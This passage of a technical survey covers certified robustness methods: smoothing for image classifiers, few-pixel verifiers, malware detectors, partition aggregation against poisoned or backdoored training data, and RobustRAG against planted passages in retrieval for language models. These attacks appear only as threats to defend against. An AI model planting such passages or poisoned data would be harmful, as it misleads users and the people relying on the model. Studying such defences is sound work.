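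The paper's own comparison suggests that the error is very large. When Lin and colleagues applied ordinary sampling with uniform noise to a network also trained without noise, it certified only 10.2% of images at radius 0.5 and 9.1% at radius 3.0, about what random guessing would achieve among ten classes. Sampling measures the actual vote shares, so such a network seems close to useless on noisy images, and the 81.0% describes the approximation, not the smoothed classifier. Among the compared methods with a valid proof, the best was a 2020 method using uniform noise, which certified 29.2% at radius 3.0. The comparison does not include Levine and Feizi's method.

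*Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints* (Voracek and Hein, 2023) makes a sounder improvement. The usual certificates also protect against impossible images with pixel values below 0 or above 1, which a defender could reject. The paper's formulas exclude these images and so certify significantly larger ℓ1 radii without changing the classifier or the noise.

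The proof for uniform noise shows why this restriction can help. Without it, an attacker with a budget of 4 does the most damage by changing a single value by 4. When values must stay between 0 and 1, the most damaging option is to change four values by 1 each. With independent noise and λ = 6.06, the product formula limits the resulting change in vote share to 29.1 percentage points, compared with 33.0 for a single change of 4. For an image whose winning class has 80% of the votes, this raises the radius under the majority rule from 3.64 to about 4.15.

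The exact method cannot benefit in the same way. With independent noise, the four changes sometimes affect the same noisy copy, so fewer copies are altered in total. With fixed offsets, the attacker can look for four values whose split points are never below 1 in the same copy. The four changes then alter different copies and together still affect the full 33.0% of the votes. Sampled splitting noise with independent split points benefits from the restriction, so it might certify more images than the exact method at large radii, though it would need much more computation per image.

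## Changes to a few pixels: where the exact method certifies less

An ℓ1 limit on an attacker counts each change in proportion to its size, while a limit on the number of changed pixels counts every change equally. Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional ℓp Threat Models*, extended splitting noise to the cases in between. For an exponent p between 0 and 1, changing one value by z adds z^p to a sum, and the ℓp distance is that sum raised to the power 1/p.

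At p = 1/2, changing a value from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the total, changing it by a quarter adds 0.5, and changing it by one brightness level adds 0.063. A limit of 8 on this total, which is an ℓ1/2 distance of 64, allows eight changes from 0 to 1 or 127 changes of one level. Under ℓ1, the same limit would allow 2,040 changes of one level.

Nobody has yet seen attacks of this kind in practice, as Levine and Feizi acknowledge. The construction is more useful in the limit p = 0, where it gives an exact certificate against changes to a few pixels.

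### Why the width of the pieces is random

Fixed-width splitting noise cuts the range of a pixel value at points 2λ apart. The chance that a cut falls between two values grows linearly with their distance z, which suits ℓ1. For an ℓp certificate, this chance must be at most z^p/g for every z. The constant g sets the strength of the guarantee, because a change whose z^p values sum to 1 over all pixels can shift a vote share by at most 1/g.

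A fixed width of g meets this condition but hides more information than necessary. At p = 1/2, it puts a cut between two neighbouring brightness levels only 1/16 as often as the condition allows. More cuts, up to that limit, would give the base classifier more information without weakening the certificate.

Levine and Feizi therefore draw the width W at random for each value. For a given W, the chance of a cut between two values is z/W up to z = W and 1 beyond that. Averaging over many widths gives a curve that rises steeply at first and then flattens:

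S(z) = P(W ≤ z) + z · E[1/W, counted only where W > z].

Their theorem gives the distribution of widths for which S(z) equals z^p/g exactly:

- With probability 1 − 1/g, there is no cut, and the noisy copy hides the value completely.
- With probability p/g, the width is 1, so there is a single cut at a uniformly random point.
- With probability (1 − p)/g, the width is below 1 and has density p·w^(p−1).

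As a check, take p = 1/2, g = 1 and two values 0.25 apart, for which S should be √0.25 = 0.5. The width is at most 0.25 with probability 0.25, and a cut then always falls between the values, so these widths contribute 0.25. Widths between 0.25 and 1 contribute 0.125, and a width of exactly 1 contributes another 0.125, which brings the total to 0.5.

By the same union bound as for ℓ1, no vote share can change by more than the sum of |δ_i|^p/g over all values. The certified radius is

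R = (g(p_A − p_B)/2)^(1/p).

Setting p = 1 and g = 2λ gives the fixed-width method again.

The middle of a piece identifies it only when the width is fixed, so with random widths the base classifier receives both ends of each piece through twice as many input channels. At an ℓ1/2 radius of 10 on CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy from 49.8% to 56.7%.

### Making the outcomes countable

The exact ℓ1 method pairs up the split positions of different pixels, which is easy because all positions are equally likely. With random widths, the ideal probabilities are arbitrary real numbers, so the outcomes can no longer be paired this way.

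One way around this is to use the same width for the whole image in each copy and to weight the votes. The certificate stays valid, but this has the same drawback as equal offsets in the ℓ1 method. At g = 18, completely blank copies would hold 17/18 of the total weight.

Levine and Feizi instead adjust the distribution slightly so that the probability of every outcome (a width together with a cut position) is a whole multiple of 1/N. They then make a list of N entries in which an outcome with probability k/N appears k times. They use the same list for every pixel value, each starting from its own fixed offset, as in the ℓ1 method, so N forward passes cover every outcome.

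An integer program finds the adjusted distribution. S(z) never exceeds z^p/g, so the certificate remains exact, and the only effect of the approximation is that the base classifier gets slightly less information. With N = 1,000 and g = 1, the two curves differ by at most 0.02. The program takes about ten minutes to solve and needs to be solved only once for each p. For larger g, Levine and Feizi add more "no cut" entries, which makes N = 1,000g.

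### Fractional certificates

The only available baseline was the fixed-width ℓ1 method, whose certificates convert to ℓp through standard inequalities. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, using the better of two forms of training for each method. The second column gives the number of values an attacker could change completely within the radius.

| Distance and radius | Complete changes covered | Converted ℓ1 certificate | Random widths |
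|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1/2, 10 | 3 | 42.7% | 56.7% |
| ℓ1/2, 40 | 6 | 28.7% | 42.3% |
| ℓ1/2, 80 | 8 | 7.0% | 16.3% |
| ℓ1/3, 90 | 4 | 35.5% | 55.7% |
| ℓ1/3, 360 | 7 | 24.8% | 44.1% |
| ℓ1/3, 720 | 8 | 6.1% | 20.8% |

At large g, both methods use essentially the same formula to convert votes into radii, so the improvement comes from the base classifier. At g = 18, the base classifier labels 60.8% of noisy copies correctly for p = 1/2 and 65.4% for p = 1/3, compared with 49.5% under fixed-width noise.

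These certificates take more computation than the ℓ1 ones. At g = 18, each image needs 18,000 forward passes, compared with 4,590 for the fixed-width method. Sampling with the usual 100,000 copies would still take more than five times as many passes as the 18,000 needed here.

On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi tested 500 images with g = 6, 12 and 18, which required 6,000 to 18,000 passes per image. One model certified many images at ℓ1/2 radii close to 80 and kept clean accuracy above 50%.

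### The limit at p = 0

As p approaches 0, every change counts as 1, whatever its size. The chance of telling two different values apart can then be 1/g even if they are only one brightness level apart, so blurring a value has no benefit. Each noisy copy either shows a pixel exactly, with probability 1/g, or hides it.

This is randomized ablation with a fixed set of masks. The pixels fall into g disjoint groups, and copy number j shows only group j. A changed pixel is visible in exactly one copy, so ρ changed pixels affect at most ρ votes:

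N = g and Δ = ρ.

With the lead L defined as for patches, the certificate covers ⌊L/2⌋ pixels. All three colour values of a pixel belong to the same group, so changing one of them counts the same as changing all three.

Levine and Feizi report that the exact method gives somewhat smaller certificates than sampled ablation, particularly on ImageNet, but takes much less time. On ImageNet, the slowest exact certificate took 100 forward passes and 0.13 seconds per image on one GPU. Sampled ablation had taken 11,000 passes and 16 seconds on four GPUs, nearly 500 times as much GPU time. The number of passes accounts for a factor of 110, and Levine and Feizi attribute the rest to differences in implementation.

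### Why disjoint groups certify less

If each vote uses 45 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image and the attacker changes eight, those 45 pixels include 8 × 45/784 = 0.46 changed pixels on average, whether the pixel groups are disjoint or drawn at random.

With disjoint groups, the attacker can pick the eight pixels from eight different groups, and each one alters a separate vote. The affected share is therefore the full 0.46. (This ignores rounding. In practice there would be 17 groups, and 8/17 is 0.47.)

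Independent random selections sometimes contain several changed pixels, and each such selection still affects only one vote. Of all possible selections of 45 pixels, 62.2% contain none of the eight changed pixels, 30.6% contain exactly one, and 7.2% contain two or more, so the affected share is only 0.38. The attacker cannot raise this share by choosing different pixels, because every set of eight overlaps the same share of selections.

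The difference between the two methods grows with the number of changed pixels. Two changed pixels affect a share of 0.115 of the votes with disjoint groups and 0.112 with random selections. The limit for a unanimous vote is 8 pixels with 17 disjoint groups and 11 with random selections. When each vote uses only a small part of the image, random selections raise this limit by about 39%, because changes that affect a share x of the votes with disjoint groups affect only about 1 − e^(−x) with random selections.

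Exact counting makes up for some of the loss because it uses the plurality rule and has no estimation error. With 10,000 random samples, that error is about half a percentage point for a vote share near 90%.

For changes to eight pixels on MNIST, random selections under the majority rule require a vote share above 87.8%. A winner with 88% meets this requirement, but its lead is at most 86.7 points, reached when the remaining 12% is spread evenly over the other nine digits. Disjoint groups require a lead of 91.8 points, so the exact method gives no certificate.

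For two pixels, however, disjoint groups can certify a prediction that the majority rule cannot. If a class has 50% of the votes and the runner-up has 20%, the lead is 30 points. Disjoint groups require a lead of only 23 points, while the majority rule requires a share above 61%.

The exact method's disadvantage should therefore be largest where the votes are nearly unanimous, as they are on ImageNet. The table uses the sampled results that Levine and Feizi published in 2019. The two columns of largest possible radii follow from the formulas for Δ.

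| Pixels seen per vote | Largest possible radius, sampled | Median radius of correctly classified images, sampled | Groups | Largest possible radius, disjoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 69 | 63 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 34 | 33 | 50 | 25 |
| 2,000 | 17 | 16 | 25 | 12 |

The sampled medians are close to their ceiling, so the votes on a typical correctly classified image are almost unanimous. In every row, the median is also higher than the limit for disjoint groups of the same size. Using more groups would raise the exact limit, but each vote would then use fewer pixels. In the sampled experiments, reducing the pixels per vote from 1,000 to 500 lowered clean accuracy from 61% to 53%.

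### A separate model for each group

Disjoint groups also allow training a different model on each group. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) calls this feature partition aggregation. Each of N models receives only its own group of features (pixels in an image or columns in a table), both in training and in use, and the models vote. The certificate is again ⌊L/2⌋ features.

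Each model sees only its own group's features, so the guarantee also covers an attacker who alters features in the training data. A feature changed in every training example and in the test input still counts only once. Hammoudeh and Lowd give the example of a sensor network in which each feature comes from a different sensor, so someone who controls one sensor can corrupt that feature throughout the data. The basic guarantee assumes that the attacker does not change the training labels.

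They also replace the plurality vote with a run-off, which Rezaei et al. had introduced for a related defence. The first round finds the two classes with the most votes. In the second round, every model votes for whichever of these two it scores higher, even if it first chose another class.

Suppose four of nine models vote for class A, three for B, one for C and one for D. Changing one vote from A to B would put B ahead, so the plurality vote certifies nothing. If the models that chose C and D both rank A above B, A wins the run-off by 6 to 3. One changed vote leaves A ahead by at least 5 to 4, and pushing A out of the top two would take at least two changed votes. The run-off therefore certifies the prediction against a change to one feature. In general, the certificate is the smaller of two numbers: how many votes can change without A losing the second round, and how many can change without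 A dropping out in the first.

Hammoudeh and Lowd compared their method with the original randomized ablation and with a tighter analysis of it by Jia et al., which uses up to 100,000 ablations per input. They used two image benchmarks and two tabular datasets, Weather (128 features for predicting temperature) and Ames (352 features for predicting house prices). The first four columns of numbers give the median certified radius, counting misclassified inputs as having none.

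| Dataset | Separate models, plurality | Separate models, run-off | Sampled, original | Sampled, tighter analysis | Seconds per input, exact | Seconds per input, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11 | 13 | 7 | 10 | 0.0073 | 5.4 |
| MNIST | 9 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 0.0029 | 0.68 |
| Weather | 4 | – | 0 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.31 |
| Ames | 3 | – | 1 | 1 | 0.00035 | 0.38 |

With an ordinary plurality vote, the exact method is about level with the best sampled one on images, one pixel ahead on CIFAR-10 and one behind on MNIST. The run-off adds two or three pixels. Clean accuracy is somewhat lower at the larger radii, at 62.4% on CIFAR-10 for a median of 13 pixels and 87.2% on MNIST for a median of 12. At a median of 10 pixels, separate models have higher clean accuracy on both datasets, 75.0% against 64.7% on CIFAR-10 and 96.1% against 93.1% on MNIST.

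Differences in settings explain most of the apparent conflict between these results and the losses on ImageNet. The best median on CIFAR-10 came from 115 models that see about nine pixels each. The best sampled setting retained 15 pixels, so ten changed pixels affect 13.8% of the votes. They would affect 14.6% if the groups of 15 were disjoint, so the overlap in random selections lowers the share by less than one percentage point. Such small groups also produce many wrong and scattered votes, and the plurality rule helps most in that case.

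The number of images certified depends heavily on how the pixels are divided among the models. Hammoudeh and Lowd assign pixel j to model j mod N, where N is the number of models, so each model gets an evenly spaced sample of the image. This certified up to 15.6 percentage points more images than random groups did on CIFAR-10, and up to 11.9 points more on MNIST. Neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information, so a random group that happens to contain several of them gives its model less to work with. For tabular data, whose columns have no such order, neither method was consistently better.

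The groups may also overlap, but finding the best certificate is then NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known. In tests, overlapping groups did slightly better than random disjoint ones but often worse than evenly spaced ones.

The exact method's main drawback is training time. Training its 115 models for CIFAR-10 or 60 for MNIST took about ten times as long as training one network for randomized ablation, although the models can be trained in parallel. On the tabular datasets, training was 18 and 60 times faster than for randomized ablation, because the separate models can be decision trees, which don't work well with randomly masked inputs. The exact method therefore also had a more suitable type of model for this data, but it still did better when restricted to linear models like those used for sampling.

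A certificate for any 24 pixels also covers any patch, or set of patches, totalling up to 24 pixels. With 180 models, the run-off certified 41.6% of CIFAR-10 images against changes to any 24 pixels. The column vote certifies 72.7% against a 24-pixel patch of the most favourable shape, but none against the least favourable, because a patch one pixel high and 24 wide touches 27 of the 32 four-column bands. For 5 × 5 squares, the column vote certifies 57.7% of images, compared with 41.0% for the run-off.

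### Verification without votes

Since 2024, exact certificates against a few changed pixels have also become practical for ordinary networks, at least small ones. These methods analyse the network itself, so they don't reduce its clean accuracy. The difficulty is the number of cases, since there are about 2.4 × 10^12 ways to choose five pixels from an MNIST image.

*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) reduces this number by checking larger sets of pixels, chosen so that every group of five lies inside at least one set. If no change to the pixels in a set can alter the prediction, all the groups inside it are safe. If the verifier can't prove this for a set, it divides the set into smaller ones.

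This check allows every pixel in the large set to change at once, which is more than the attacker can do. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) tightened it. When a verifier bounds the network by a linear function, the worst effect of changing t pixels is the sum of the t largest individual effects, which is easy to compute. This bound made the 2024 verifier 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest benchmarks.

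Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FocusBranch*, divide the cases more flexibly, by how many of the changed pixels must lie inside a chosen set. For five changed pixels, they verified 87.2% of the candidate cases on fully connected networks, in 75 seconds on average, and 85.9% on convolutional networks, in 151 seconds. The best earlier verifier reached 42.5% and 61.4%, respectively.

These percentages can't be compared directly with the voting results because they are not certified accuracies over a whole test set. They still affect which method to choose for small networks and small attacks, where a defender can now often get an exact answer without masking any of the image. When a verifier of this kind can't prove an image safe, it can also find an altered image that changes the prediction, whereas a vote with too small a lead doesn't show whether such an image exists. Deng and colleagues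 tested networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, but none for ImageNet. Voting is still well ahead for larger attacks. Hammoudeh and Lowd's median certificate on MNIST covers 12 pixels and takes three milliseconds.

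## Programs, training sets and retrieved text: votes over separate parts

When the groups of pixels are disjoint, each altered pixel changes at most one vote. The same bound holds for any input that a defender can divide into separate parts, such as stretches of bytes in a program, subsets of a training set or single documents found by a search. Unlike images, which have a fixed size, programs, training sets and texts can grow or shrink. If parts are defined by position, inserting one item can move every later item into a different part and change every vote. The certificate therefore depends on how the defender assigns items to parts.

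### Windows of a program file

Some malware detectors read a program's raw bytes and label it malicious or benign without running it. MalConv, a widely used neural network for this task, takes 2 MB of input. It adds zeros to the end of shorter files and drops everything after the first 2 MB of longer ones. *DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides this input into N non-overlapping windows of b bytes and retrains MalConv to classify single windows. Each window's label counts as one vote, and a tie counts as malware.

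An attacker who overwrites m consecutive bytes can touch at most

Δ = ⌈m/b⌉ + 1

windows. The extra window is there because the stretch can begin in the middle of one. A malicious file has a certificate if its malware votes exceed its benign votes by at least 2Δ. A benign file needs one vote more, because it would lose a tie. Even two overwritten bytes can fall on either side of a boundary, so the smallest useful value is Δ = 2, which covers every stretch up to the length of a full window.

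The table shows the results on recent programs, half of them malicious. MalConv without the vote classified 98.6% of them correctly.

| Windows N | Window size b | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at Δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 512 KB | 98.2% | 12.2% |
| 8 | 256 KB | 97.8% | 40.9% |
| 12 | 171 KB | 95.9% | 46.2% |
| 16 | 128 KB | 93.3% | 49.2% |
| 24 | 85 KB | 90.2% | 54.0% |

Smaller windows lower clean accuracy because each window is less likely to contain enough evidence of malicious behaviour. They raise certified accuracy at Δ = 2, but each certificate covers fewer bytes.

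Certified accuracy is far below clean accuracy in every row, probably because many programs are short. DRSM ignores windows that hold only padding, since they carry no information. At Δ = 2, a malicious file needs a lead of four votes, so its contents must reach into at least four windows. With eight windows, no program shorter than 768 KB can be certified. A benign program would need five votes, so it cannot be certified at any length when there are only four windows.

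In the text of their paper, Saha and colleagues report certified accuracies of 37% to 64% for an attack on 200 KB, a tenth of the input. Their detailed results for the test set are lower, from 12% with four windows to 47% with twenty.

### Why inserted bytes break the guarantee

Saha and colleagues allow the attacker to insert bytes as well as overwrite them, but their formula for Δ covers only overwriting. If an attacker inserts one byte at the start of a file, every later byte moves by one place, and the last byte of each window moves into the next. All N windows change, so Δ = N and no lead is large enough for a certificate.

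One of the nine attacks Saha and colleagues tested works this way. It enlarges the header at the start of the program and fills the new space with bytes chosen to mislead the classifier. On 200 malicious programs, it succeeded 98% of the time against plain MalConv, 72% against four windows and 78% against eight. Appending bytes at the end, which does not shift the program, succeeded 10% of the time against four windows and 7% against eight. Saha and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the shifted windows may be the reason. With 16 or more windows, the header attack succeeded at most 2% of the time, but no certificate guarantees this.

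Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, use the structure of the file to prevent the shift. A Windows program consists of headers followed by sections, such as code and data. Their method pads the headers and each section with zeros to a multiple of b before dividing the file into windows. If an attacker adds a section or lengthens an existing one, the later sections move by a whole number of windows, so their windows keep the same contents. Their votes also stay the same, because the classifier labels each window without knowing its position. An insertion in the middle of a section would still shift the rest of that section, so the guarantee excludes it.

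Their windows are also much smaller, between 512 and 4,096 bytes, and the number of votes grows with the file instead of being fixed in advance. A 100 KB program has 200 votes with 512-byte windows. Small windows matter most for short files. A 10,000-byte program has only three windows of 4,096 bytes, and a patch that crosses a boundary could change two of them.

### The lead needed after an insertion

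Overwriting a window can change its vote from malware to benign, which reduces the lead by two, while inserting a window can only add a benign vote, which reduces it by one. Gibert and colleagues therefore require a lead of 2Δ against overwriting but only Δ against insertion, where Δ = ⌈m/b⌉ + 1 in both cases.

The second condition can be one vote too weak. Suppose a program has four windows. Three vote malware, including the last one, which is half full, and one votes benign. If the attacker appends m = b bytes, the condition requires a lead of two, which the program has. But the new bytes first fill the last window, which can change its vote to benign and make the count 2 to 2. The remaining bytes create a fifth window, which can also vote benign, so the program is classified as benign by 3 votes to 2. A lead of ⌈m/b⌉ + 2 would be safe here.

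The proof also leaves out a change to the file's header. An attacker who adds a section must list it there, which changes at least one more existing window, and each such window can reduce the winning margin by another two votes. With hundreds of votes per file, these corrections should barely change the published percentages, but software that issues certificates should include them.

The results below are for MalConv with 512-byte windows, on programs of up to 1 MB. Attack size is given as a share of each file's length.

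| Attacked bytes, as a share of the file | Certified accuracy, one overwritten stretch | Certified accuracy, inserted bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| 20% | 88.2% | 93.7% |
| 30% | 80.5% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.6% |
| 80% | – | 65.1% |
| 90% | – | 43.1% |
| 100% | – | 0% |

Overwriting 20% of a file lowers certified accuracy about as much as inserting 40%, and overwriting 45% (40.3%) about as much as inserting 90%. This is consistent with the vote count, in which an overwritten window can reduce the winning class's lead by twice as much as an inserted one.

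The defense lowered clean accuracy from 97.0% to 96.1% with MalConv and from 98.7% to 96.2% with another network, AvastConv. The certified accuracies are much higher than DRSM's, but Saha and colleagues measured attacks in bytes on a different collection of programs, so the figures are not directly comparable.

Gibert and colleagues also attacked 500 malicious programs by combining five manipulations, including inserted sections and 10,000 appended bytes. The vote detected 85.2% of the altered programs, above the certified 81.6%, while plain MalConv detected 33.0%. Two sampled defences, which mask or delete random bytes, detected 25.0% and 66.0%. The attack used a genetic algorithm, and a stronger search might lower all these detection rates.

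An attacker can still defeat the defense by adding as many bytes as the program already has. Padding a program to twice its size is easy and does not affect how it runs, so this limit is more serious than the one for images, where the attacker would have to cover half the picture.

The exact count takes little computation because each byte of the file falls in only one window. On a CPU alone, the vote took 0.054 seconds per program, compared with 0.013 for plain MalConv. The sampled defences process nearly the whole file for every copy, so they took about 0.28 seconds with 20 copies and about 1.5 seconds with 100.

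### Poisoned training data

In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the examples a model learns from instead of the input it classifies. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) defends against attackers who insert or delete a limited number of training examples. It divides the training set into N disjoint subsets, trains a separate model on each and has the N models vote on every test input.

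A hash function, which turns an example into a number by a fixed rule, assigns each example to a subset. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after division by N. The result depends only on the example itself. If examples were assigned by their position in the list, one insertion would move all later examples into other subsets, just as an inserted byte shifts the windows of a program.

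Inserting or deleting one example therefore changes one subset, one model and at most one vote. For ρ insertions and deletions, Δ = ρ. With the lead L defined as for image patches, the prediction is safe as long as

ρ ≤ ⌊L/2⌋.

Suppose 700 of 1,200 models vote for "7" and 200 for "1". The lead is 500, so no combination of up to 250 insertions and deletions can change the answer (249 if "7" would lose a tie). Altering an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the new version may go into a different subset. A limit of 250 changes therefore covers 125 altered examples.

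The proof requires that an unchanged subset always produces exactly the same model, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each subset before training and fix the random seed. They use a different seed for each subset, which makes the models' errors less alike and improves the vote.

The median certificate in the table is the number of insertions and deletions at which certified accuracy falls to 50%. The last column is the measured training time per model times the number of models.

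| Dataset | Models N | Accuracy of a single model | Clean accuracy of the vote | Median certificate | GPU-hours to train all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 |

On MNIST, 3,000 models learn from about 20 digits each. Half of their individual answers are wrong, but the errors are spread over many classes, so the vote is right 93% of the time. CIFAR-10 images are much harder to learn from a few examples. Even with 1,000 images per model, the vote is right only 70% of the time, and the median certificate covers nine changes in a training set of 50,000.

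Using more models raises the largest possible certificate, which is N/2, but lowers the accuracy of each model. For CIFAR-10, the median reflects only part of this trade-off. With 250 models, clean accuracy is so close to 50% that certified accuracy falls below 50% after very few changes. But against 20 changes, 250 models certify 34.0% of the test images, while 50 models certify only 19.4%.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that this limit comes from the task itself. It conjectures that the number of poisoned examples any method can tolerate is roughly the size of the training set divided by the number of examples needed to learn the task. The paper shows that if the conjecture is true, Deep Partition Aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that its models learn from as few examples as possible.

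The guarantee also applies to backdoor attacks, in which poisoned training examples teach a model to react to a trigger, such as a small mark on the image. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the trigger must not fool models trained on clean data. The certificate only ensures that the poisoned models answer as clean ones would.

### When only the labels change

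If the attacker can change labels but not images, all the images remain trustworthy. Levine and Feizi therefore let every model use all the images without their labels, plus the labels from its own subset. A network first learns general visual features from the unlabelled images, once for the whole ensemble, so each model needs only a few labels. The method assigns images to subsets by their position in a sorted list. Because the attacker cannot insert or remove images, these positions stay fixed, and one changed label affects only one subset.

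On CIFAR-10, 1,000 models, each trained with about 50 labels, reached 89.0% clean accuracy and a median certificate of 392 changed labels. The best earlier method, by Rosenfeld et al., had reached 175. That method smooths over random label changes. Its certificates are also exact, but only because it uses linear classifiers, for which a formula gives the result. On MNIST, the partition method certified 645 changed labels at 93.9% clean accuracy, while Rosenfeld et al. certified fewer than 200 at less than 60%.

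### Why sampling is so expensive here

Smoothing an image classifier takes one forward pass per noise sample, but smoothing over training sets requires training a new model for each noisy version. Gaussian smoothing usually uses 100,000 samples. At the 1.49 minutes that Levine and Feizi needed for each of their 50 CIFAR-10 models, training that many models would take 103 days on one GPU. Levine and Feizi gave the need for a very large ensemble as a reason why true randomized smoothing is less practical against poisoning.

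Deep Partition Aggregation trains only N models, and together they process each training example once per pass through the data. This takes about as much computation as training one model on all the data, apart from a fixed overhead for each model. Most of the computation happens before the first test input arrives, and certifying an input then takes only N forward passes.

A sampled defence can also reuse its models for all test inputs, and it can use fewer models, though this increases the estimation error. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) compares the published results on CIFAR-10. Against 10 poisoned examples, the exact method certifies more than 46% of test images and the sampled methods less than 40%. Against 20, the figures are about 34% and less than 25%. The sampled methods also allow a 0.1%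 chance of error. Some of them cover a slightly broader kind of attack, which accounts for part of the gap.

All these percentages assume that the attacker can poison the training set anew for each test image, but a real attacker has to choose one set of changes for all of them. Wang and colleagues compared the two cases on CIFAR-10 with 50 models and a single inserted or deleted training example. They could certify 67.9% of the test images individually, but no single change could push accuracy on the whole test set below 68.8%.

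### Finite Aggregation and Run-Off Election

The simple certificate assumes that every vote an attacker changes was originally for the winner. Finite Aggregation, the method of Wang and colleagues, uses the actual votes to show that an attacker can often do less damage. It divides the training set into kd pieces instead of k subsets and trains kd models, each on d pieces. Each model still trains on 1/k of the data, and each example is now used to train d models instead of one.

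One poisoned example affects d of the kd votes, the same share as before. But these d models are a known group, and some of them may already vote for the rival. Poisoning can reduce the lead by two votes for each model in the group that voted for the winner, by one for each that voted for a third class, and by none for each that voted for the rival. Suppose d = 10 and a group has seven votes for the winner, one for a third class and two for the rival. Poisoning this group reduces the lead by at most 15 votes, compared with 20 under the simple rule. The certificate holds if the lead is larger than the total loss from the ρ most damaging groups.

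With d = 32, Finite Aggregation raised certified accuracy against 10 changes on CIFAR-10 from 46.4% to 50.3%, and against 300 changes on MNIST from 77.1% to 80.2%. Clean accuracy hardly changed. But the method requires 32 times as many models. For MNIST, that means 38,400 models and almost nine days on one GPU at the training speed Levine and Feizi measured.

Run-Off Election, published by Rezaei and colleagues in 2023, changes only how the models vote. It introduced the two-round vote that Hammoudeh and Lowd later used for groups of pixels. The second round uses scores the models have already computed, so it needs no extra training. Rezaei and colleagues reported gains of up to 3 or 4 percentage points in certified accuracy, about as much as Finite Aggregation achieves with many more models.

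### Retrieved passages and graphs

Many question-answering systems search for relevant passages and then give them to a language model along with the question. An attacker who plants one false passage among the search results can influence the whole answer, because the model reads all the passages at once. RobustRAG, introduced by Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, instead has the model answer the question from each passage alone and then combines the answers.

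For a multiple-choice question, the answers are combined by an ordinary vote, with one passage per part. Suppose the search returns ten passages and the attacker can plant one, which displaces one of the others. Then Δ = 1, and a lead of three votes guarantees that the attacker can't change the answer, however ties are broken. The order of the passages doesn't matter, so planting one at the top of the list doesn't change the votes from the remaining passages.

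Free-text answers are harder to count because correct ones may use different words. RobustRAG can collect the keywords from all the answers, keep those that occur often enough, and ask the model to write a final answer from them. One planted passage can change each keyword's count by at most one, so the attacker can add or remove only keywords near the threshold. To certify an answer, the defender runs the model on every set of keywords the attacker could produce and takes the worst result. Another version combines the model's next-word predictions instead of its whole answers.

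With ten passages, the system makes ten short calls to the model instead of one long one, and the keyword version makes one more. Separating the passages also lowers accuracy, because no single call can connect facts from different passages.

A hash can also divide graphs, such as networks of users or citations. Li and Wang (2025), in *AGNNCert*, assign each edge to one of N subgraphs according to the two nodes it connects. A classifier labels each subgraph, and each label counts as one vote. Adding or deleting an edge changes one subgraph, so ρ changed edges affect at most ρ votes. With 60 votes for one class and 30 for another, the certificate covers 14 or 15 changed edges, depending on the tie rule.

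An attacker who controls a node can affect more subgraphs under this scheme, because the node's data appear in every subgraph that contains one of its edges. Li and Wang therefore offer a second scheme, which replaces each edge with two one-way links and puts all links leaving a node into the same subgraph. The node can then pass information to others in only one subgraph, however many connections the attacker gives it.

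### Text that shifts

Text isn't divided into sections like a program or into separate items like search results. Adding one word shifts all the later ones, so windows at fixed positions fail for the same reason as in DRSM. The usual solution is still sampling. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses it to certify text classifiers against a limited number of inserted, deleted or replaced words (the edit distance).

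Their method deletes each word at random with a high probability and closes the gaps, so the remaining words don't show their original positions. Suppose the deletion rate is 90% and the attacker inserts one word. The inserted word is deleted from 90% of the copies, and these are distributed exactly like copies of the original text. One insertion can therefore change a vote share by at most 10 percentage points. By a similar argument, r edits leave at least 0.9^r of the copies unaffected. That is 53% for six edits and 48% for seven, so a unanimous vote guarantees the result against up to six edits.

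CERT-ED, an earlier method with a fixed deletion rate of 90%, comes close to this limit on easy tasks. Its average certified radius was 5.0 edits on SpamAssassin, a collection of spam and legitimate emails to be classified. AdaptDel raises the deletion rate for longer texts, which can lose more words and remain recognizable. It keeps about 23 words of an average email, which has 228, and about 23 words of an email twice as long. The longer email's deletion rate is therefore 95%, which raises the limit for a unanimous vote to about 13 edits. Since an attacker can change the length and thus the deletion rate, the proof has to cover every combination of insertions, deletions and replacements up to the certified radius.

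On SpamAssassin, AdaptDel reached an average radius of 6.3 edits with 97.7% clean accuracy. A version that uses training data to choose how many words to retain reached 12.4 edits with 96.9% clean accuracy. The undefended model's clean accuracy was 98.0%. On Yelp reviews, where the task is to predict one of five ratings, AdaptDel's average radius was only 1.0 edits, and clean accuracy fell from 69.3% to 57.0%.

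These certificates use 1,000 samples to choose the class and 4,000 to bound the vote shares, with a 5% chance of error. Certifying a text took about two to four seconds on an Nvidia A100. Trying every possible deletion instead would take 2^228 (about 4 × 10^68) forward passes for an average email.

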